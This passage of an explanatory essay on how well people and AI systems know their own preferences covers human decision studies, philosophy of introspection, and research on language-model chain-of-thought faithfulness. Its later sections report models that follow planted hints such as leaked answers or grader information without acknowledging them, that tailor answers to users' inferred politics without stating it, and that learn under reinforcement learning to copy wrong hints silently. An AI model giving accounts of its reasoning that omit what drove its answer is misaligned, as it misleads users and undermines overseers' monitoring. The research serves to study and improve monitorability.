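Two findings give reason to doubt this alternative. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, although they should have had more memories to use. Observers who resembled the participant in characteristics such as age and gender were also no more accurate, although they should have shared more of the participant's assumptions. But the second test is weak, because two women of the same age may have very different feelings about small homes.

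Memory of the task itself could also have given participants an advantage. Ruth might decide after a few pairs to choose the biggest home unless the traffic is terrible, and stick to this for the rest of the study. To describe her method, she would only have to remember her decision. An observer would have to discover the rule from dozens of tables while remembering the earlier ones. Ruth would still have privileged access, since nobody else knew what she had decided. But Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own plans and what they are attending to, so this kind of self-knowledge is compatible with their argument. Remembering a decision is a weaker explanation of how people knew the relative importance of several attributes, because few people plan to give traffic a third as much weight as size.

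Morris and colleagues suggest a stricter experiment using small visual cues, which can change how people weigh attributes in ways they would be unlikely to guess. If people exposed to such cues could accurately report how their weights had changed, their memories and beliefs about themselves would not easily explain that accuracy. Researchers have since tried something similar with language models.

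### What decision scientists expected

Before publishing, Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 researchers and others in decision science and asked them to predict the results. On average, they expected reported and fitted weights to correlate at 0.44, but the actual correlations were 0.80 and 0.86. Only three people predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32.

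Some of those who made the predictions may not have expected so many participants to rely on one attribute, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. But the predictions were also far below the results for participants who used several attributes. The prediction that 36% of participants would describe their method correctly was accurate.

The experts' pessimism about how well people know their weights is understandable, since the early studies found less self-knowledge and Nisbett and Wilson's paper was very influential. The experts' forecast shows that the findings were not obvious to people who knew the field, but it doesn't make the findings more reliable.

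### Who knows their own weights best?

Some participants described their weights almost perfectly, while others did worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tried to explain this variation using many measures, including tests of attention and reasoning and questionnaires on which people rate their own insight. None of them predicted accuracy after correction for the number of statistical tests. So if Ruth says she understands herself well, that is no reason to trust her account of her weights more than anyone else's.

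Some of the variation was probably noise, and noise would hide any link with the questionnaires. Each person's score depends on nine attributes. If we treat these as a sample of those the researchers could have used, a person whose true correlation was 0.8 could easily score anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95.

Cash and Oppenheimer's first study suggests that noise is not the whole explanation. They measured the distance between people's reported and fitted weights on both days, and the distances on the two days correlated at 0.59. So some people do seem to know their weights better than others, at least from one day to the next. If accuracy was equally stable in the studies by Morris and colleagues, they should still have found a strong link between accuracy and self-rated insight, but they could have missed a weak one.

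Knowing their own weights may also help people choose a little better. In Cash and Oppenheimer's third study, people chose among three songs from written descriptions and then listened to them. Only 40% had chosen the song they enjoyed most, and they didn't know their weights significantly better than the rest. Among the rest, people who knew their weights less accurately missed out on more enjoyment, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.22) and the researchers had not planned to analyse this group separately.

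### Choices outside the laboratory

The experiments made self-knowledge easier in several ways. Participants saw every attribute that could matter, listed by name. They knew to pay attention to how they were choosing, and they described it immediately afterwards. The three choice studies excluded between 16% and 22% of the people recruited, some because they had misunderstood the questions or not paid attention. The results therefore show what attentive people can report under good conditions, and people who don't think about how they are choosing may know less.

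The number of choices may have helped too. Anyone comparing a hundred pairs of homes on nine attributes has a good reason to settle on a simple rule, which is easy to describe. Cash and Oppenheimer suspected that long studies have this effect, which is one reason they asked for only 14 choices. In their studies, just 8% of people said they had given more than 70% of the weight to a single attribute. But their method couldn't show how many people used only one attribute, because it pulls extreme weights towards the group average.

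Low stakes could make people's reports either less or more accurate. People might think less carefully about an imaginary flat than about a real one, and so remember less about how they chose it. But a real choice is more complicated and may take weeks, and by the end the buyer may have forgotten why she rejected the first few places she saw. Morris and colleagues also note that the weights people use in such tables may differ from those they would use when looking for a real home.

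A table like this would not have included the influences that shoppers missed in Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study. If a home's position on the page affected participants' choices, they could not have reported it, because they weren't asked about it. So although they were accurate about size and traffic, they may have been unaware of other influences.

Morris and colleagues expect people to be less accurate about social choices, where they may not want to know or admit their own prejudices. Ruth's choice of employer was partly social. She had no table showing how honest the firm was, so she had to judge from the people who interviewed her. She may have trusted one of them because of his accent, and taken that trust as evidence that the firm was honest.

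## Is there a settled value for a self-report to track?

Comparing people's reported weights with their fitted weights assumes that they had weights to report, and that these stayed the same while they made their choices and described them. Some psychologists think people often construct their preferences when asked, and might reach a different answer if the question took another form. If Ruth's regard for honesty is like that, she had no earlier value against which to check her 9.

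### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed people pairs of bets such as these:

- P bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- $ bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average:

P bet: (0.99 × $4) − (0.01 × $1) = $3.95

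$ bet: (0.33 × $16) − (0.67 × $2) = $3.94

In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who would rather play the P bet should ask at least as much for it as for the $ bet. But 127 of the students asked more for the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The table shows how often each combination of answers occurred.

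| | Asked more for the P bet | Asked more for the $ bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the $ bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Carelessness would produce some reversals. To check whether it could produce this pattern, Lichtenstein and Slovic assumed that each student had one true preference in each pair and sometimes misreported it, at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a and d be the shares of consistent answers (P both times and $ both times), b and c the shares of inconsistent ones, and p the probability that a student truly prefers the P bet. Then

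p × (1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

With the figures in the table, the right-hand side is about 0.29, but p × (1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is a half. If p were a half, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common whatever the error rates, but one was about fourteen times as common as the other. Indifference is not a good explanation either, because students who reversed had reported preferences as strong as those of students who didn't (3.10 and 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4).

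In a smaller experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. The experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider before giving their final ones, yet 11 still reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

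Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards. The P bet needs hardly any adjustment, but the $ bet needs a large one. People don't adjust enough, so students asked for an average of $3.56 more than the $ bets were worth. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and people pay more attention to the odds. One student said that looking at the odds for one task and the points for the other "gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

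Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with a student who chose the P bet over the $ bet three times out of three, but priced the P bet at 400 points each time and the $ bet at 500, 650 and 550. If he acted on these answers, he could lose points without playing either bet. The experimenter could sell him the $ bet for 550, swap it for the P bet, and buy the P bet back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer with neither bet. When the experimenters pointed out such inconsistencies to 11 students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing how they could lose points in this way, and two insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings.

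These results show that at least one of the two answers was not a direct report of a settled value, but the students may still have had one. Their choices may have expressed a preference that their prices distorted. Another experiment supports this: reversals were less common when people said how much they would pay for a bet, and they did not inflate their prices for the $ bets. But nobody has an independent record of the true preference, so a theorist who says that choices reveal it needs a reason to trust choices over prices.

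### Choosing, matching and rating

People also give the same attribute different weights in different tasks. In a 1975 experiment by Slovic, people considered two baseball players, one with the better batting average, and filled in the number of home runs that would make them equally valuable to a team. When they later chose between these equally valued players, they mostly took the one with the better batting average, the attribute they considered more important. Psychologists call this the prominence effect. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that the more important attribute counted most when people chose between options, less when they rated them, and least when they made them equal. According to *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, this is because people rely on the main attribute when they need to tell options apart.

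Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, found the effect in decisions about whom to save. Participants stated how many men a medical project would have to save to be as attractive as one that would save 100 women. Between 88% and 95% gave an answer that valued men and women equally. When they had to choose between the two projects, over 80% of them helped the women.

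Somebody who thinks the projects equally good still has to pick one, and a very slight preference could decide which. The 80% measures how many people leaned towards women, not how far, so it doesn't show that they secretly valued women's lives much more. People may also have been reluctant to write down a number that openly made one life worth less than another. Still, a researcher would have reported no preference from the first question alone, but a widespread one from the second alone.

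This complicates the comparison between reported and fitted weights, because if Ruth gives honesty more weight when she chooses than when she rates, the two sets of weights will differ even if she describes both correctly. Lee and Hare (2021), in *Evidence Accumulates for Individual Attributes during Value-Based Decisions*, found signs of such a difference in six snack datasets. Models that let the importance of each attribute differ between rating and choosing explained people's choices better than models that kept it constant. The finding is provisional because the paper was a preprint and the abstract of the 2023 published version introduces the work differently.

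### Evaluations that shift with the choice

People can judge the attributes of options differently once they have begun to favour one. Lee and Holyoak (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, analysed the answers of 50 people who rated 100 snacks from 1 to 100 for overall appeal, pleasure and nutrition, chose one snack from each of 50 pairs, and then rated all the snacks again. The gap in overall appeal between paired snacks typically moved by 2.8 points in favour of the chosen snack, and by more when the choice was hard. The gap in pleasure moved by about one point. The shift in nutrition, which is closer to a matter of fact, was smaller and could have been chance.

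Some of this could happen without any change in what people like. Suppose Ruth's true ratings of two snacks are 62 and 58, but by chance she first rates both at 60. She chooses the snack she really prefers, then rates them again at close to 62 and 58. Her ratings now favour the snack she chose, though her tastes haven't changed. Chen and Risen made this objection in 2010, and found such a shift even when people gave both sets of ratings before they chose. Later studies found a larger shift when the choice came between the ratings, so choosing itself seems to have some effect.

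Lee and Holyoak found a similar pattern when, between the first and second sets of ratings, people did a task other than choosing, such as judging how similar two snacks were. They conclude that thinking about options gives people a more precise sense of what those options are worth to them. On that reading, people begin with a rough value and refine it, which is a milder claim than saying they had none. An average shift of 2.8 points on a 100-point scale also leaves most of the original rating intact.

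Lee and Holyoak cite other studies that found shifts before people had committed to a choice, in decisions about flats and legal disputes as well as snacks. Ruth might therefore have begun to think the firm more honest as she warmed to the job. Her statement that she took the job because the firm seemed honest would then partly reverse cause and effect.

### Strawberry jam

Giving reasons can change an evaluation too. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate brands of strawberry jam. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than students who just rated the jams. In a second study, 243 students evaluated college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course, and both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither.

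Wilson and Schooler's explanation resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their behaviour. A student who has to say why she likes a jam mentions whatever is noticeable and easy to put into words, such as how chunky it is, though this may have had little to do with why she likes it. She then adjusts her rating to fit the reasons she gave. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) say that attitudes change when a reason that conflicts with them happens to come to mind.

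Experts are a questionable standard for what a student enjoys, since a student who likes a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake. This weakens the common reading of the experiment, that thinking spoils people's judgement. Wilson and colleagues accept that changing an attitude is not in itself harmful and that the new attitude might be better informed. They suspect harm because they think people usually form satisfactory preferences if left alone. The jam study was also small, with about 25 students in each group if the groups were equal.

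The more important result for self-reports is that asking for reasons changed the ratings. If an interviewer asks Ruth why honesty matters before asking how much it matters, her rating may be different. It may also be different if the interviewer asks her to pay attention to how she chooses, as participants in the home and film studies had to do. The students may have kept their original liking for the jams and reported something else, so the changed ratings don't mean they had no liking until they rated them.

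### Who should get the kidney?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked at how steady people's moral judgements are, because developers who train AI systems on such judgements usually collect them only once. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life the patient would gain, and past drinking and violent crimes. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions, typically about two days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session.

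On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They changed their answers more when the considerations were more evenly balanced, and when their own judgements depended on more features. Keswani and colleagues argue from patterns like these that the changes were not just random.

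However, someone with fixed weights and a constant tendency to make errors would also be less consistent in close cases. Suppose Ruth chooses between patients by the same probability formula as between job offers, with c again at 10. She would depart from her usual answer 5% of the time if one patient was better by 0.3, and 18% of the time if the difference was 0.15. She would be as inconsistent as the real participants even though her weights never changed.

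A better sign of change is inconsistency that grows with time. If people give each feature a fixed weight, models fitted to two sessions should agree equally well whether the sessions are two days apart or ten. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell as the gap grew, but only slightly (a rank correlation of −0.12). Some people relied more and more on their most important feature. They may have been tired or may have worked out what they cared about, and we can't tell which from their choices. Another group kept changing the weight they gave each feature. An AI model trained on an individual's answers was wrong 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the steadiest one.

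The people who completed all five sessions also scored and ranked the features by how much each had influenced them. Their scores differed from the importance inferred from their choices, and the gap was largest for the people who gave the steadiest answers. These people seem to have used only a few features while reporting that more of them mattered, the same mistake that psychologists described around 1970. The difference between groups is borderline (p = 0.05), and the groups did not differ significantly in how well they ranked the features. But the results don't support the idea that people with steadier judgements describe them more accurately.

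### Prices and principles

A defender of settled values can reply that most of these experiments asked about things on which few people have a settled view. Hardly anyone has ever put a price on a gamble or on saving birds from oil, so it is no surprise that people improvise. Value priorities, by contrast, stayed much the same over three years in the New Zealand study, and people gave steady answers even about imaginary kidney patients when most considerations pointed the same way.

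Unfamiliarity can't fully explain this, because people have thought about whether men and women matter equally, and their answers still depended on the task. Many of the people in the Swedish park also defended the reverse of moral opinions they had given minutes earlier. But a person can be settled on one question and unsettled on a closely related one. Ruth might rank honesty above pay throughout her adult life and have no fixed view of how much pay she would give up for a slightly more honest employer. Her general rating would then have a stable value to match, while a precise weight would depend partly on how the researcher obtained it.

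Some weights seem to last at least a day or two, since weights fitted to people's first choices of homes predicted most of their later choices. This is evidence against the idea that people start afresh every time. It is weaker evidence against construction in general, because people faced the same task on both days and could have constructed the same preference twice.

### Four philosophers on getting it wrong

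Philosophers disagree about what Ruth is doing when she answers, and so about what would count as an error in her report. Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people know their own judgements, decisions and values only by interpreting themselves, with the same mental faculty they use to understand others. On his view, Ruth has extra evidence because she can hear her inner speech and feel her discomfort, but she still has to work out what they mean. The comparison with strangers doesn't refute him, because a participant who silently thought "too noisy" forty times had evidence to interpret that her observer lacked.

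According to Carruthers, Ruth is wrong if she misidentifies the state that guides her behaviour, and a perceptive friend could correct her. If she has no settled state, she may still find an interpretation, which will seem to her like plain knowledge. This view is hard to test because its defenders can attribute almost any advantage people have over observers to inner speech or feelings.

Eric Schwitzgebel is more pessimistic about the evidence, arguing in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that people are often wrong even about their current conscious experience. Many think they see a wide area in clear detail, until they try to identify a playing card held at the edge of their vision. People also disagree about whether thinking has a feel of its own beyond images and inner speech, even though they can all examine their own thoughts. If he is right, Ruth could misjudge whether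 she feels a pull towards the truth, and asking her at the time would not prevent the mistake. Critics can point out that he favours difficult cases, and that people seldom seem to be wrong about a severe toothache.

Schwitzgebel treats attitudes differently from experiences. On his account, to have an attitude is to be disposed to act, feel and think in a certain pattern, and a person can fit only part of the pattern. Ruth, who accepts lower pay to work for honest employers but lies to her sister, would be partway between valuing honesty and not valuing it, so a simple yes or no to whether she values honesty would mislead.

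Alex Byrne thinks people mostly answer questions about their own beliefs and desires by looking at the world. The idea comes from Gareth Evans, who observed that when someone is asked whether she believes there will be a third world war, she considers the state of the world, not her own mind. In *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), Byrne turns this into a rule that if something is the case, you should believe that you believe it. Anyone who follows the rule gets a true answer, because someone who concludes that war is coming already believes it. His rule for desire is roughly that if an option is desirable, you should believe that you want it.

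The second rule is less safe. A depressed man can see that a walk would do him good but have no wish to go. Similarly, Ruth could see that honesty is good without valuing it, and she would then be wrong to conclude that she values it. Byrne's view also explains how answers can vary without error. What looks desirable depends on what Ruth is considering, so she could give different answers today and next week and be correct both times.

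Richard Moran agrees that people look outwards, but gives a different reason. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), he argues that when Ruth asks herself what she believes or intends, she is usually deciding what to believe or do, based on her reasons. Her answer has authority because she makes up her own mind, and it commits her to that belief or intention. He contrasts this with a patient who accepts her analyst's evidence that she is angry with a dead parent but sees no reason for the anger, and knows about it much as she would know about somebody else's.

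If Moran is right, a change in someone's answer after they think about their reasons needn't be a measurement error, because they may have just made up their mind. This explanation fits moral opinions better than ratings of jam. Nobody can decide to enjoy a taste because the arguments favour it, so a student who changed her rating after thinking about her reasons may still have enjoyed the same jams as before.

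### A value that someone never acts on

Martin, a colleague of Ruth's, says that candour matters to him more than almost anything else at work. He is sincere and can give his reasons for this. In ten years, he has never told his manager or a client anything unwelcome, even when he had nothing to lose.

Moran requires that a person's attitude actually follow from his reasons, and sometimes it doesn't. He therefore isn't committed to the view that saying what one values is enough to settle it, which is hard to accept because it would mean that Martin values candour whatever he does. On Moran's view, Martin has concluded that candour deserves his loyalty but has not come to value it. The difficulty is that Martin can't discover this by going over his reasons again, since they are as good as ever. He has to look at his record, which his colleagues can see as well as he can.

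Martin's feelings matter too. If he lies awake after every evasive meeting, he may value candour but lack courage. If he never notices that he has been evasive, it is much harder to say that he values it. In the second case, Carruthers would say that Martin has mistaken his own fine words for a commitment. Byrne would say that he has seen correctly that candour is good but wrongly inferred that he cares about it. Schwitzgebel would say that he talks as if he values candour but doesn't live that way.

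Martin's statement gives other people a claim on him, which is central to Moran's account but secondary in the others. When he says that candour matters to him, Ruth can reply that he should tell the client about the delay, and he can't answer that he was only predicting his own behaviour. In his first week at the firm, he might have begun to value candour by making the statement, and it would have been too early to call it false. After ten years, the same words are a poor guide to what he values, even if he says them sincerely.

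## Do AI systems' accounts of their own reasoning name what drove the answer?

Suppose Ruth asks an AI system which of two job offers to accept, and mentions that she is leaning towards the first. The system recommends the first and gives its shorter commute as the reason. Someone could check whether the commute made the difference by asking the same question again without mentioning her preference, which takes a few seconds. Nobody can rerun Ruth's own decision to change jobs three years ago in this way, because she remembers making it.

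AI systems of this kind run on language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which changes the numbers. The model uses the last layer's activations to calculate how likely each possible next word is, adds a word to the text, and repeats the process. Many recent models, called reasoning models, work through a problem in writing before they answer. People often read this text, called a chain of thought, as a record of how the model reached its answer.

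A model's fluent explanation is weak evidence of what drove its answer, because models learn from text full of people explaining themselves. After training on thousands of explanations of why people took jobs, a model can produce a plausible one without using any information about how it made its own choice. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves in much the same way. Even a true self-description may not come from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its developers trained it to.

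### Planted hints

Researchers can test a chain of thought by giving a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it:

acknowledgement rate = switches where the chain of thought acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

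In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues changed models' answers, for example by attributing one option to an authority, and found that the chains of thought didn't mention this influence. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave two reasoning models six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

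Both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six kinds of hint with 12 open models, which anyone can download and run, and 498 questions. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate was lowest for hints about an earlier answer (35.5%) and hints that a professor favoured an answer (53.9%).

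Someone who sees only the final answer is less likely to see the hint mentioned than someone who also reads the chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the chains of thought and the answers separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". Of the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, 55.4% had such a word only in the chain of thought, 32.4% in both places, 11.8% in neither, and 0.5% only in the answer.

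| Type of hint | Cases | In the chain of thought but not in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier answer to the same question | 652 | 72.2% |
| Leaked or stolen answers | 3,239 | 62.7% |
| Information about how a grader scores answers | 2,854 | 56.2% |
| Metadata attached to the question | 1,538 | 55.4% |
| A visual pattern | 186 | 40.9% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,037 | 38.7% |

The figure varied even more between models than between hints. It was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained a word connected with the hint, although 93% of its chains of thought did. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best acknowledgement rate in the first study, left the hint out of its answer after mentioning it in the chain of thought 92.5% of the time. A developer who read its reasoning would therefore find it much more open than a user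 who saw only its answers.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. Words such as "source", "sequence" and "evaluation" can appear in a long chain of thought for reasons unrelated to the hint, which would exaggerate the gap between the reasoning and the answer. Mentioning a hint is also different from acknowledging its influence. A model may write that a professor favours B, go through the options, and settle on B without writing that the professor's opinion influenced its choice. With the professor's opinion as the hint, 97.5% of the chains of thought contained one of the keywords, but the language model used as a judge in the first study found that only 53.9% acknowledged the hint's influence.

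The second study also counted a model as following a hint whenever it gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. But the model might have given some of those answers without the hint, like the student who said "Tide" because her mother used it. In those cases, there was no influence to acknowledge.

### Preferences in emails and notes

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, set a stricter standard, under which a chain of thought passed only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the person's preference. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, a cue suggested that the person was liberal or conservative. The cue was either in the user's message or in material the model received through a tool, such as a program that fetches emails. It was either a plain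 summary of the person's views or raw data, such as browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

The researchers left out cases in which the model took a firm position even without a cue. They then calculated

unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose chain of thought states the decision)

If half of a model's answers follow the preference and 40% of those come with a stated decision, the other 60% are tailored without one, which is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30% of all answers.

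All 15 open models tested stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when the same wording came in a message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. Failure to recognise the preference probably does not explain this, since the 11 models that took a separate test identified the person's side more than 80% of the time. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between messages and tools.

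Between 43% and 58% of the answers followed the preference, depending on the type of cue. Some of these may have matched it by chance, so a model that didn't say it was following the preference wasn't always leaving out a real influence. A second language model judging the same texts found stated decisions more often for every model, but the differences between types of cue remained. How often models leave out the preference's influence is therefore less certain than the pattern across cues. For Ruth, this pattern would mean that a system is more likely to record that it favoured the first job for her sake if she stated her preference in her question than if the system found it in her emails.

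### When models write down what they use

A model that has to decode a hint in several steps may need its chain of thought to do so, and the hint will then appear there. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested such hints on eleven models without instructing them to hide anything. Unmentioned use of the hint did not exceed 30% for any combination of model and hint type. It stayed low even where a model could have decoded the hint without writing out the steps, so necessity alone doesn't explain why models mentioned it. The researchers suspect that training had made writing out the steps a habit.

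Training can also have the opposite effect. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct, so it could get about 75% of the answers right by copying the hints. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but still rarely mentioned them. If the reward depends only on the answer, a model gains nothing by mentioning where the answer came from. When the researchers changed the training so that the answer depended more on the chain of thought, the model mentioned hints more often and copied fewer wrong answers from them.

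Tests with planted hints show whether a chain of thought mentions one influence researchers already know about, but not what the model could report if asked directly. A model that leaves a professor's opinion out of its chain of thought might or might not be able to describe that opinion's influence correctly when asked.

### Weights chosen at random

Morris and colleagues proposed testing whether people can report changes that researchers make to the weights they give to attributes when choosing. With a language model, researchers can choose the weights themselves, as Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability*. The researchers invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random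 weight between −100 and +100, and Macbeth always took the flat with the higher weighted sum. The models trained on 50 choices by each character, but the training examples never stated the weights.

The researchers then had each model make new choices on each character's behalf and fitted weights to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had learned to choose much like the characters. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The table shows how well these reported weights correlated with the fitted ones.

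| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, which had not trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters with no random weights, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters with no random weights, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Because the weights were random, a model couldn't succeed by common sense. Most people prefer high ceilings, but Macbeth was as likely to want low ones, so a model that guessed from what people usually like would be wrong about half the time. The original models' reports confirm this, since they hardly correlated with the weights. The models also couldn't have worked out the weights by looking back at their choices, because they had made those choices in other conversations.

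To train the models to report their weights, the researchers showed them the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations of about 0.75 therefore come from characters whose weights the models had never seen written down. Plunkett and colleagues point out that these correlations are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The comparison is rough, though, because the human figure is an average of correlations calculated separately for each person, while the models' figures combine the attributes of all 100 characters.

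The results for new characters are harder to interpret because common sense can again help the model report accurately. A model asked what cereal Jean Valjean would buy may use the same general beliefs to choose for him and to report his weights. The choices and reported weights would then agree even if the model had no information about how it chose. Training in self-report did raise these correlations, so it also helped with choices that the researchers had not shaped. Some of the gain may have come from learning to use the scale better, for instance by giving negative weights more often.

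Even the results with random weights don't show that the models introspected. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on Macbeth's choices might also have taught the models to describe his preferences correctly. They would then be reporting a stored description, much as D.B. could rate his own character without recalling anything he had done. The weights were also Macbeth's, so a reader who had studied his 50 choices could work out that he likes low ceilings, and might describe his preferences as accurately as the models did. The experiment shows that models can accurately report weights they were never told, but it doesn't test whether they have privileged access to them.

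Studies have found mixed evidence that language models can report on themselves better than an observer could, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field. In one study, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests that the first model had information the second lacked. But the first model could have produced its answer internally and then described it, which requires no knowledge of why it would give that answer. Another study compared models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities that models assign to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

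### Using the same parts to choose and to report

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, examined the internals of models that had learned random weights in the same way. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on the choices of 100 characters and tested it during training.

| Stage of training | Correlation of fitted weights with the characters' weights | Correlation of reported with fitted weights |
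|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose correctly long before it could report how it was choosing, and it never trained on self-reports. Smaller models in the same family also learned to choose well but didn't come to report the new weights accurately. So a model can learn to act on a preference without becoming able to describe it correctly. The delay alone doesn't show whether the accurate reports came from a stored description, because one could have developed later in training.

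The researchers then tested whether the model used the same internal parts to choose and to report. If it did, changing those parts would affect both, and the report would depend on the thing it described. They trained 32 pairs of models, each on the choices of one new character. In each pair, the model built on the later checkpoint reported its weights accurately and the one built on the earlier checkpoint didn't, though both chose well. The researchers estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two sets of scores. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same parts mattered in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36).

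Where the network stored the preferences also seemed to matter. The later checkpoint stored them about five or six layers earlier, perhaps early enough for the parts that produce descriptions to use them. A smaller model with 40 layers reported its weights much more accurately when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. This result is better evidence than the checkpoint comparison because the researchers controlled where the model could store what it learned.

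These results make it less likely that accurate reports come from a separate stored description. But 0.34 is far from 1, so most of the pattern differed between the two tasks. The accurate models all shared one starting point and the inaccurate models another, so longer training, rather than accuracy itself, might explain some of the difference in similarity. So far, the method has distinguished accurate from inaccurate reports only in this artificial setting.

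### Injected concepts

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, altered models' activations directly and asked whether they detected the change. To represent the concept of an ocean, for example, Lindsey used

concept vector = activations after a request to talk about oceans − average activations after the same request about other words

Lindsey added this list of numbers to the activations at one layer while the model responded to a prompt. In the prompt, Lindsey explained that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether the model detected one. Some trials had no injection.

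Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state has to be accurate. It also has to depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The state has to influence the description internally, not through text the model has already written, because a model that keeps writing about oceans could infer from that text that something is wrong. Finally, the model has to register that it has the thought before putting it into words. A model may fail this last condition if researchers make it more likely to write "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may write "I am thinking about" and then "love" only because that is now the most likely next word.

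Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before writing the word, named the concept correctly and remained coherent. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. Even if its true rate of false claims were 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 trials would be about 5%, so false alarms can't explain the 20%.

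The model failed in several ways. When injections were weak, it usually reported nothing. In one reply after an injection of "ocean", it denied having any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When injections were too strong, it wrote as if the concept had taken over, or produced nonsense.

To check whether injections simply made the model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey repeated them while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answered no. Yes answers did not increase. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought just so that it could write about oceans. When it was allowed to write about any concept if it detected nothing, its success rate was still 18%. But when Lindsey did not explain the experiment and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies showed signs of introspective awareness.

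Lindsey didn't test the fourth condition directly, and describes the ability as highly unreliable. The replies also included claims that the experiment couldn't check, such as how intense or unnatural the thought felt.

### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

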